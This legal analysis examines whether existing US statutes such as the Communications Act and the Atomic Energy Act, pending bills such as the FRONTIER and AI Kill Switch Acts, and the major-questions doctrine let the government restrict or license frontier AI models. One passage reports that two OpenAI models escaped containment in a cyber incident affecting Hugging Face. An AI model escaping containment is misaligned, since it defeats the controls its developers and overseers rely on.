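- The FCC's chairman must open a proceeding on whether the agency should set a national standard for what AI developers report and disclose, which would override any state law that conflicts with it.
- White House advisers must draft a proposal for legislation.

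None of this requires an AI company to do anything. An FCC standard might, and it would then be a reporting requirement based on communications law instead of the DPA. The order cites statutes for the tasks it gives Commerce and the FTC but not for the FCC's, so the FCC must find its own authority.

The FCC's 90-day deadline also depends on Commerce, because it runs from the publication of Commerce's list of state laws. If Commerce had published the list on its own deadline of March 11, 2026, the FCC would have had until June 9. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the list had still not appeared, so the 90 days had not begun.

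The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had promised senators in December to open a proceeding and said the agency was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. In January Carr argued for a national standard, saying that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in a year and that a startup could not hire 50 lawyers to release a product, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026). The FCC had apparently adopted no standard by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a review of the year published on November 29, lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement as the main attempts to override state laws, and mentions no FCC proceeding.

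### Whether the FCC could override state AI laws

The FCC had already asked, in a separate inquiry into state and local obstacles to building wired networks, whether it should eventually also look at state laws that limit uses of AI. Section 253 of the Act lets the FCC override state and local rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service, or have that effect.

The trade association INCOMPAS and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the inquiry. According to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026), INCOMPAS wanted the FCC to examine state limits on AI in network management, fraud prevention and permit automation. This is a reasonable use of section 253 if a state law keeps a network from operating. But INCOMPAS defended the idea partly on the ground that it "does not regulate AI models writ large", whereas a reporting standard for AI models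 would.

Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the inquiry. They argued that if section 253 covered decisions made by software, the FCC would have to regulate the whole economy, "from self-driving cars to the practice of law". Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* lists the state AI laws they gave as examples, including rules on rent-setting, consumer scams and automated decisions about people's lives. Their argument is the stronger one, because a state law that makes a developer publish a safety plan does not stop anyone from running a telephone network.

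The FCC's best argument for a disclosure standard comes from an earlier net neutrality case, *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), in which the appeals court in Washington upheld a rule requiring broadband providers to disclose their network practices. The FCC had based the rule on section 257, which concerns barriers facing small businesses in both telecommunications and information services. Carr's complaint about startups and lawyers would fit that purpose. However, the court reviewed the FCC's reading under *Chevron*, and the rule applied to companies that run communications networks. Requiring a laboratory to report how it trained and tested a model would go well beyond that.

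Even a valid disclosure rule would not automatically displace state laws. The same 2019 ruling struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules, because an agency that lacks authority to regulate a subject also lacks authority to override the states on it. Supporters of preemption can cite *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange*, a 2018 Eighth Circuit decision holding that state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of leaving such services unregulated. That holding would help a company challenge a state AI law, but it is an awkward basis for a new federal reporting duty, which would itself regulate the service.

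The FTC has gone further than the FCC. It voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power. By then Colorado had replaced its 2024 law with a milder one, before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

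Congress could grant the missing authority or override state laws itself. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would not affect generally applicable laws. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. That change would give AI companies a national minimum but not the single standard that the December order sought.

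## The Atomic Energy Act of 1954: secret data and licensing

The Atomic Energy Act lets the government stop a laboratory from publishing its own work, but this power covers only nuclear information. The Defense Production Act gives no such power, and neither does the Communications Act in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Act also contains a detailed licensing system for reactors and nuclear material, which shows how Congress writes a law when it means to require federal permission for a whole technology.

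### Information that is secret from birth

In the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954), restricted data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of that material to produce energy.

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. It makes no difference who produced the data or whether an official has ever seen it. A physicist who works out a bomb design without government money or documents has produced restricted data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Ordinary information becomes classified only if an official decides to classify it and the government owns or controls it.

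The Federation of American Scientists' history *Security Classification of Information* describes the 1954 Act and its 1946 predecessor as the only US statutes that set up a program to restrict information. The government has seldom applied these restrictions to private work. The best-known example is SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company developed and the Energy Department classified in 2001.

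The Energy Department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy powers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited its licensing of civilian nuclear power. Under the U.S. Code's *Control of Information* provisions, the Energy Department must declassify restricted data that people can publish "without undue risk" to defense and security. It makes this decision jointly with the Pentagon when the data concerns the military use of atomic weapons, and the president decides if the two disagree. The statute gives the president no power to add subjects to the restricted data category, so an executive order could not place AI research in it.

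The penalties are much heavier than those in the Defense Production Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section, a person who discloses such data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. A person who lacks that intent but has "reason to believe" the data will be used for either purpose risks up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. Both offences apply to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully".

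The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction before any disclosure occurs, if the Energy Department judges that someone is about to violate the Act. This provision appears in the U.S. Code after the section *Photographing, etc., of Commission installations*. The court can issue the injunction only if the department proves its case.

### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, is the main test of these powers against a publisher. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for The Progressive magazine explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. On February 27, 1979, an editor sent it to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that much of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued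 on March 8.

The magazine argued that the information was already public. Judge Robert Warren agreed that some of it was, but found that the article explained concepts vital to the bomb that no public source had correctly described. Warren also gave weight to the skill needed to pick out the relevant facts and put them together. He gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine.

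Warren doubted that anyone could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it might save a medium-sized country time. He reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, while a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". On March 26 he barred publication of the restricted data. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different, partly because no specific statute had supported the government's position.

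The magazine tried again in June, after learning that two weapons reports containing the key concepts had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Warren refused to lift the injunction in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) opinion. The government had declassified the reports by mistake, and he held that this did not put them in the public domain. He also found recent newspaper and magazine articles on the subject too speculative to change the result.

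The case ended because a Madison newspaper printed a letter on September 16 by Charles Hansen, a programmer, with a diagram of a hydrogen bomb and a list of its main components. The Justice Department announced the next day that it would drop its suit, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) in a one-word entry on October 1. The magazine published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

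Warren's ruling therefore binds no other court. No appeals court has decided whether Congress may make a private person's own ideas secret, or whether a collection of public facts can become restricted data. The free-speech objection to the injunction is also unresolved.

### A model that can describe a bomb

Suppose a developer plans to post a model's weights online. Energy Department testers with security clearances ask the model 1,000 questions about weapon design, and 40 of its answers contain accurate information that the government has never declassified.

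Those 40 answers are probably restricted data, because they concern the design of atomic weapons and the definition has no exception for machine-written text. It is less clear whether a plausible but wrong design would count. The developer cannot easily sort the answers itself, because checking them requires knowing the secrets.

Textbooks and declassified reports are not restricted, so the training data is mostly unrestricted. A leaked weapons report would still be restricted, even if it had spread across the internet, because under Warren's reasoning a leak or a clerical error does not declassify it. In 1979 the government also argued that public facts can become secret when someone combines them. That argument would be stronger against a collection assembled to teach weapon design than against a general copy of the web.

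The weights are the hardest to classify. The criminal provision covers "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data", which is broad enough to give the government a serious argument. It also lists a "model" among the things that can contain such data, but in 1954 that meant something like a scale model, so the coincidence proves little. Much depends on how the model produces its answers:

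- If the model memorized a secret report and can repeat it, the weights incorporate the report much as a compressed file would.
- If the model works out the design from ordinary physics when a user asks, the weights resemble the trained mind of a physicist. Taylor's ability to calculate the bomb's power was not itself restricted data, though the result might have been.

Bullock and colleagues expected that a sufficiently advanced model might infer restricted data from public sources. The claim that the weights themselves are secret is weakest in that case. A court could still block their release without deciding whether the weights are secret, if it accepted that posting them was a way of disclosing the data the model could infer.

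The Energy Department's best first step would be a letter telling the developer what the testers found. The developer might have had no reason to believe its model would help a foreign weapons program until it received the letter. It would then be in much the same position as The Progressive's editors, whom officials warned twice before the government sued. If the developer went ahead, the Attorney General could seek an injunction.

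The injunction could be narrow if the developer kept the model on its own servers. The government asked The Progressive to delete only certain technical passages, and a court could similarly order a filter for nuclear questions. But a filter that caught 95% of the dangerous answers would still let through two of the original 40, and the judge would have to decide whether that was acceptable. If the developer planned to release the weights, only a ban on release would work, because users can remove a filter from weights they have downloaded.

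The department could not use the Act to halt training, because the offence is communicating data to a person, and a training run that nobody outside the company sees does not do that. The Act also does not give the department a general power to make developers submit models for testing. Section 161 lets it issue orders to protect restricted data that people receive through activities authorized under the Act, but this developer received nothing from the government and needed no authorization to train a model.

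Bullock and colleagues describe a more ambitious use of the Act. The department, which already runs a permit system for access to restricted data, could issue a rule declaring that models failing certain safety criteria are likely to produce such data, and require permits for them. They foresee free-speech challenges and difficulty in proving, before release, that a developer had reason to expect harm. The rule would also treat a prediction about a model as if it were data. A court would have good reason to reject a licensing system based on what models might produce, even if it might accept an injunction based on 40 actual answers.

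### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

None of this applies to a model that is dangerous only because it can break into computers or help design a pathogen. The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses energy from nuclear fission or another nuclear transformation, which excludes malware and pathogens regardless of how many people they could kill. A few cases overlap, such as a model that explained how to sabotage enrichment centrifuges. Its output might disclose restricted data about the enrichment process, but the hacking technique itself would not be restricted data.

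The gap was already apparent in the Progressive case, when the Federation of American Scientists told Warren that recombinant DNA research might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. Congress has since outlawed biological and chemical weapons, but it has not made the underlying science secret from birth.

Bullock and colleagues point out that the weapons laws let the government sue to stop someone from knowingly helping to make such weapons. The government might argue that releasing a dangerous model counts as knowing help, but it has never used these laws against a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. It would also be harder to prove that a developer knowingly helped a weapons program than to prove that it had reason to believe its data would cause harm.

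### Licensing that Congress spelled out

The Act's licensing provisions are a useful standard for judging claims that an older law already covers AI. Section 101 forbids anyone in the United States to make, possess or use a reactor without a licence. Other sections set out the classes of licence, the qualifications of operators, the grounds for revoking or changing a licence, the right to a hearing and the penalties. The NRC fills in much of the detail by rule, but Congress itself decided that the activity requires a licence and named the agency that issues it.

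The Act spells out even its emergency power. Section 108 lets the Commission suspend licences and take back nuclear material, but only after Congress has declared a war or national emergency. It would be odd if a president had a broader implied power to suspend AI development, which Congress has never made subject to licensing, than the Act gives over reactors.

The NRC could not extend its licensing to data centers by calling them nuclear facilities. It decides by rule which equipment counts as a nuclear facility, but the equipment must be able to use nuclear material or be specially adapted to use atomic energy. A reactor that powers a data center therefore needs a license, but the data center's chips do not.

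### The Texas nuclear waste case

Even an explicit licensing law can leave disputes about what it covers. In September 2021 the NRC licensed a private company, Interim Storage Partners, to store up to 5,000 metric tons of spent reactor fuel in west Texas for 40 years. Texas and a local landowner, Fasken Land and Minerals, objected.

In *Texas v. NRC* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out the licence. The NRC had relied on its power to license possession of the nuclear materials in spent fuel. The court held that the Act allows such licences only for listed purposes, which do not include private storage away from a reactor. It also invoked the major-questions doctrine, citing decades of political conflict over where to put nuclear waste.

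That was an aggressive use of the doctrine, because the agency had claimed the power since 1980, the federal appeals court in Washington had accepted its reading in 2004, and nuclear waste is central to the agency's work. If storing nuclear waste can raise a major question under a statute about nuclear material, a rule on AI training under a statute about radio or industrial mobilization would be more vulnerable to the same challenge.

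The Supreme Court reversed the decision on June 18, 2025, by six votes to three, without deciding whether the licence was lawful. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that only a party to the agency's proceeding could bring this kind of challenge. Texas had merely submitted comments, and the NRC had refused Fasken's request to become a party. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have found the licence unlawful.

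The Fifth Circuit's reasoning is therefore not binding, but the Supreme Court did not reject it. For AI, the ruling on who may sue matters mostly to outsiders. If Congress used the same review procedure in an AI licensing law, a developer that was refused a licence could go to court as a party, but a state or rival company that objected to a licence would have to join the agency's proceeding early or risk losing its chance to sue.

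### Classifying AI research

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider whether the government could classify dangerous AI research as it does nuclear research. They accept that no agency has this power now and that Congress would have to grant it clearly. They see the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent because it covers research by private companies and universities.

The early history of fission research shows how secrecy can work. In 1940 physicists in the United States, encouraged by Leo Szilard, began to hold back papers on nuclear fission. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

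Such secrecy is much less likely to work for AI research. The Act's drafters could describe the dangerous information fairly precisely, since few people need to know how a bomb is designed. A rule covering "all data concerning the design of frontier models" would include much ordinary computer science, and the same training method can improve a medical model and a hacking tool. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium also helped nuclear secrecy work. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI has lower physical barriers and see this as a reason for a strong classification system. But it is also a reason to expect the system to fail, because a competitor who rediscovers a method can use it on rented chips.

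A government defending such a law would have to show that a publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Warren could find such a threat in an accurate description of a hydrogen bomb, but a paper on training models more efficiently would be several steps away from any particular disaster.

Mark and Scher also describe the Act's disclosure offence as requiring intent to injure the country or help a foreign one, but they leave out the "reason to believe" offence, the basis for the 1979 injunction. A law that copied only the intent requirement would hardly affect a researcher who published in good faith. A closer copy of the Act would restrict disclosure of a narrow class of dangerous results, such as instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, whether a person or a model produced them. That would leave most AI research open and be easier to defend in court.

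### The bills that would grant power over models

Members of Congress have tried to create the missing authority through legislation. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) proposed an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before deployment. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the main threshold in President Biden's order, and defined deployment to include open-source release. Its findings cited testimony that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme risks from such models. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

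Two federal bills followed on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped containment in a cyber incident that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Congress has not passed either bill.

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed as H.R. 9925 in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict work on a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill would also limit state AI laws.

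The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that developers would have to report incidents and keep the technical ability to shut their models down. The bill would apply to AI companies that generate at least $500 million a year, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that one of the sponsors, Nathaniel Moran, had already introduced a separate incident-reporting bill in June.

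| | Atomic Energy Act licensing | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | NRC | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security, consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What the power covers | Reactors and nuclear material | Development, deployment and internal use of frontier models | Advanced models of large AI companies |
| When it applies | Before the activity starts | On a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; provisional orders need only a preliminary determination | When the government finds an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security |
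| What the agency can do | Refuse, change, suspend or revoke a licence | Suspend or restrict the model | Order the company to shut down, suspend or slow the model |

Both bills name the technology, the official and the action, which no existing statute does for AI. A court could easily find clear authorization in either bill for an order against a particular dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act's reference to development would also support an order to stop training. But section 8 requires a finding about a model, so it would be a poor basis for an indefinite cap on all large training runs. The 2024 Senate bill came closer to the NRC's approach, because its review would have taken place before release.

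The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the two House bills as early attempts at a framework. It recommends that any power to restrict models come with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override restrictions. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for access to the courts, since section 189 provides for hearings and judicial review.

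## The major-questions doctrine from West Virginia v. EPA to the 2026 tariff ruling

The older statutes do not mention AI models, so the government has to rely on general words such as "allocate", "services" or "device" to defend an AI order. Under the major-questions doctrine, a court requires clear authorization from Congress before accepting that a statute grants a power of vast economic and political significance. The government can therefore lose even when its reading of the text would win an ordinary case.

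The doctrine grew out of separate disputes over several decades. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the FCC's power to "modify" the rules for filing rates did not let it abandon rate regulation. In 2000 the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, even though nicotine fits the statutory definition of a drug. The agency had repeatedly denied having that power. The usual wording of the doctrine comes from Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in 2014 that Congress must "speak clearly" if it wants an agency to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. The first majority opinion to invoke the doctrine by name was *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), according to the Cato Institute article "West Virginia v. EPA."

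### The two steps

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote that opinion, described an approach with two steps:

1. The court decides whether the claimed power is major, considering its history, its breadth, and its economic and political significance. In most cases these considerations change little, and the judge reads the statute in the usual way.
2. If the power is major, the government must point to "clear congressional authorization" for it. A merely plausible reading of the text no longer suffices.

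At the first step, judges consider what the government's reading of the statute would allow it to do, as well as what it has done so far. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assured the Supreme Court that it could not demand changes to the electricity supply that were exorbitantly expensive or made the grid unreliable. Roberts answered that the agency alone would then be weighing cost and reliability for the whole country, and that its reading might let it force coal plants to stop generating power altogether.

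The Court has set no dollar threshold for applying the doctrine. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the think tank Policy Integrity interpreted the 2022 ruling as a test of whether a power is "unheralded" and whether it transforms the agency's authority. If both conditions must hold, an expensive rule of a familiar kind does not trigger the doctrine. Most of the cases fit that reading, though Roberts has also treated economic significance as a separate reason to doubt a claimed power.

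Congress can satisfy the second step without using particular words. In the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "monetary exactions on foreign imports" would have authorized tariffs just as well as the word "tariff". But the wording has to be more specific than a broad verb such as "regulate". Judges also look at how Congress has granted the same power in other laws. Other trade laws refer to duties by name, and some cap them at 15% or 50%, limit them to 150 days, or require an investigation and public hearings first.

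In practice the two steps overlap. Roberts counted the novelty of the EPA's plan as a reason to call the power major. In the tariff case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh used novelty to judge whether the authorization was clear. A challenger who shows that no earlier administration claimed the power is therefore likely to benefit at both steps.

### Evictions and vaccine rules

The main cases between 2021 and 2023 all involved broad wording and a large program:

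| Case | Wording the government relied on | What it tried to do | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Measures "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Halt evictions | Nearly $50 billion | Blocked, 6–3 |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "Safe and healthful working conditions" | Require vaccination or weekly tests at work | 84 million people | Blocked, 6–3 |
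| *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) | A general power over safety in healthcare facilities | Require vaccination of healthcare staff | Millions of workers | Allowed, 5–4 |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "Best system of emission reduction" | Move electricity generation away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs | Rejected, 6–3 |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "Waive or modify" student-aid rules | Cancel student debt | $430 billion | Rejected, 6–3 |

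The Court decided the three pandemic cases on emergency requests, while appeals were pending. In August 2021 it ended a nationwide eviction moratorium that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had imposed to slow the spread of COVID-19. It plausibly did, since people who lose their homes often move in with others. But the majority thought the statute too weak a basis for such a measure, calling it a "wafer-thin reed". The agency had never claimed so much power under it, and Congress had extended the moratorium once but not a second time. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the broad wording allowed even greater restrictions.

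In January 2022 the Court blocked the workplace vaccine rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had based the rule on a 1970 law about dangers at work. COVID-19 was dangerous at work, but people could also catch it at home, at school or at a ball game. The majority held that OSHA could set workplace safety standards but not broad public health measures. It found it "telling" that the agency had never adopted such a rule in half a century. The three dissenters pointed to the agency's express power to issue emergency standards and to the scale of the crisis.

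On the same day, the Court allowed a different vaccine rule to take effect. The Department of Health and Human Services had required staff vaccination at hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. The statute did not mention vaccines, and the federal government had not traditionally required healthcare workers to be vaccinated. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

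The main difference was how well each rule fitted the agency's ordinary work. The health department already told these facilities how to protect patients, including from infection, and states commonly required vaccinations for healthcare workers. The rule was also a condition on federal money, whereas OSHA's applied to private employers in almost every industry. The majority in *Missouri* did not discuss the major-questions doctrine by name. Kavanaugh later cited the case as proof that a general grant of power can support a major policy. That seems a fair reading, but the case helps only an agency that can show a similar fit.

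### How the EPA lost in West Virginia

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which dates from 1970, requires the EPA to find the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated" for a type of polluter, and to set a limit based on how much pollution that system would prevent. Subsection (d) extends this requirement to existing plants when other parts of the Act do not already cover the pollutant. Before 2015, the EPA had used the subsection for only four pollutants from five kinds of source. Each time, it based the limit on equipment or methods a plant could use to run more cleanly, such as a filter for acid mist or a flare to burn off landfill gas.

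President Obama's Clean Power Plan of October 2015 used the subsection for carbon dioxide. The EPA defined the best system as a combination of three measures:

- coal plants would burn coal more efficiently;
- gas plants would generate more electricity and coal plants less;
- wind and solar power would replace some generation from both coal and gas.

Most coal plants were already close to their maximum efficiency, so nearly all the reductions had to come from the second and third measures. The EPA's limits were so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them just by operating more cleanly, and they were even stricter than the limits for new plants. An operator could comply by generating less, investing in a gas plant or wind farm, or buying credits from cleaner producers. The EPA expected coal's share of national electricity to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030. Government models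 predicted that dozens of coal plants would close, tens of thousands of jobs would be lost, and retail electricity prices would stay 10% higher in many states.

The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, the Trump administration repealed it in 2019, and a federal appeals court threw out the repeal in January 2021. The Biden administration then said it would write a new rule and not enforce the old one. The justices decided the case anyway, because the government still defended the plan's approach and had not promised to give it up.

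Roberts gave several reasons for treating the power as major. The EPA had found it in an old provision that Congress had meant to fill gaps, and was using it to move from asking how cleanly a coal plant could run to deciding how much coal the country should burn. The agency had admitted that electricity transmission and storage were outside its traditional expertise. Congress had also repeatedly considered and rejected a system of tradable carbon permits, which the plan would have introduced anyway.

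The government then had to show clear authorization, and its only basis was the word "system". Roberts called the word "an empty vessel" without its context, because almost any set of measures is a system. The government noted that Congress had used the same word for permit trading in its acid-rain program. Roberts replied that permit trading could be a system without being the kind referred to in section 111.

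Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Breyer and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, argued that Congress had deliberately chosen a broad word, in a major law about a major problem, and had given the job to the agency that deals with air pollution. She also suggested that the EPA could reach the same result by ordering coal plants to convert to gas, a change at each plant. Roberts doubted that the agency could do that either. This is a weak point in the majority's reasoning, because the difference between cleaning up a plant and replacing it is partly one of degree.

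The holding was narrow. The majority rejected an unusual use of section 111 but declined to say whether the section covers only measures at individual plants. In *West Virginia, the Inflation Reduction Act, and the Future of Climate Policy*, Doniger (2023), a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, emphasizes that the ruling left the EPA able to limit power plants' carbon emissions in traditional ways.

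### Student loans

A 2003 law lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" rules on federal student aid during a national emergency. Citing the pandemic, the Biden administration relied on this law for its plan to cancel about $430 billion of debt. The Court ruled against the plan in June 2023. Roberts found that the ordinary meaning of the words did not cover a new program of mass cancellation, and added that a power of this size needed clear authorization. Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law broadly so that the Secretary could respond to unforeseen emergencies.

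The case is a warning to the government because the statute was neither old nor obscure, student aid is part of the Education Department's normal work, and the department had used the same law before. Size alone made this use look new, since the earlier ones had been far smaller.

### The factors that judges name

Opinions in these cases return to the same considerations, though no judge treats them as a scorecard:

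- Cost and reach. Every program that lost affected tens of millions of people or tens of billions of dollars, or would have changed a whole industry. So did at least one that survived, since Kavanaugh called the healthcare vaccine rule "undoubtedly major".
- Novelty. Judges infer that if officials with every reason to use a power have gone decades without claiming it, they probably do not have it. This is the most consistent theme of the rulings against the government.
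- An old or obscure provision. An agency looks suspicious when it finds a vast power in a rarely used clause, or uses a law about one problem to solve another.
- Expertise. A health agency should expect trouble if it regulates housing, as should a workplace regulator that makes rules for public health.
- Refusal by Congress. Judges become more skeptical if Congress has considered the same policy and turned it down.

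The last factor is weaker evidence than judges sometimes suggest. A bill can fail because members dislike it, run out of time, or think the agency already has the power. Congress's failure to pass a carbon-trading law in 2009 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1970. But it does show that the policy is politically contested, which is relevant to whether it is major.

No single factor is decisive. In the tariff case, Gorsuch agreed that tariffs fall within the president's usual work but still sided with the challengers, because the claimed power was new and the statute's wording was general. In *Missouri*, the government prevailed even though the rule was new, because the rule belonged to work the department already did.

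### The tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and used the Act to impose tariffs. The drug tariffs began at 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most Chinese goods. The trade-deficit tariffs were at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. After several increases, the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and 12 states sued.

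On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act does not authorize tariffs. Roberts wrote for all six on the meaning of the text. The Act lists nine things a president may do to foreign transactions, such as block, prohibit and regulate them, and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. Many other laws grant a power to regulate, but the government could not find one where that power included taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities but cannot tax it. The Act also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxing would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

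Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of Roberts' opinion that relied on the major-questions doctrine. Because fewer than half of the justices supported those parts, they are a plurality opinion, whose reasoning does not bind lower courts as a majority's would. Roberts argued there that the doctrine applies with special force when the president claims Congress's power over taxation. No president had used the Act for tariffs in nearly 50 years. The government also hurt its case by pointing to projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, more than nine times the student debt at stake in 2023. Roberts rejected the government's requests for exceptions to the doctrine for emergencies and foreign affairs.

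Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result without the doctrine. The Act combines its nine verbs with 11 kinds of transaction, making 99 possible powers. Kagan observed that a power to impose tariffs would be "the odd man out", because none of the other 98 raises revenue. It would also let a president bypass the limits in every ordinary tariff law just by identifying a foreign threat. Jackson added that committee reports from 1941 and 1977 described a power to control or freeze foreign property, not to tax it.

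Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He accepted the doctrine and agreed that the tariffs were of major significance, but thought Congress had authorized them clearly enough. His argument depended on what "regulate" and "importation" meant in 1977. In 1971 President Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff on almost all imports, which the government later defended successfully in court under an earlier law containing the same words. In 1976 the Supreme Court unanimously let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust the imports". A year later, Congress reused the wording of the law that had been used to defend Nixon's tariff. Kavanaugh also found it odd that a president could ban all Chinese imports but not charge $1 on them. As an alternative ground, he would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine.

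The majority answered that the Nixon case was a single, expressly limited decision by a specialized court, and that Ford had acted under a law that mentions duties and gives the president wider discretion. It considered tariffs different in kind from bans because tariffs raise money. Gorsuch applied the four factors Kavanaugh had used (novelty, past interpretations, expertise and obscure wording) and found that three favored the challengers. He noted that the government had relied on this wording for tariffs only once in 85 years.

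The history Kavanaugh cites is better evidence than the government had in most of the earlier cases. The disagreement over it shows how much the novelty factor depends on what a judge accepts as a precedent. Kavanaugh thought one tariff under the predecessor law and one set of oil fees under a similar law made the power familiar. Gorsuch considered them isolated events and thought a president needs something closer to a settled practice under the statute itself.

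Six of the nine justices still accept the doctrine, though they disagreed about how it applied to tariffs, so the vote does not show that the doctrine is in decline. Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent of it, and Thomas and Alito joined his opinion. *West Virginia* was a majority opinion and remains binding.

### A constitutional safeguard or common sense

The six do not agree on why the doctrine exists. Gorsuch sees it as a safeguard for the separation of powers. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and officials have a strong incentive to exploit loose wording in old laws. If the courts mistakenly found a power in a statute, the mistake would be hard to undo, because the president can veto any bill that takes the power back and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Gorsuch therefore wants judges to require a clear statement from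 Congress, even if the government's reading of the statute is more natural.

Barrett sees the doctrine as part of the ordinary reading of a statute. In the student-loan case she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says "make sure the kids have fun". A babysitter who takes the children to an amusement park for two days has arguably followed the instruction, but most people would say the parent did not mean that. Similarly, a reader who knows how the Constitution divides power will expect Congress to make the big policy decisions itself. Barrett would not require an explicit statement if other clues showed that Congress had handed over the decision.

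Gorsuch replied that the example works only because the babysitter is acting for someone else. If one parent left the children with the other and gave the same instruction, the trip might be fine. In his view, the skepticism therefore comes from a rule about delegated power, not from the meaning of "fun". He also doubted that common sense explains the tobacco case, since nicotine is a drug in everyday speech as well as under the statute. Barrett answered that she had never relied on common sense alone, and that legal background is part of the context. She asked why judges should interfere if the Constitution lets Congress grant a power and a statute is best read as granting it.

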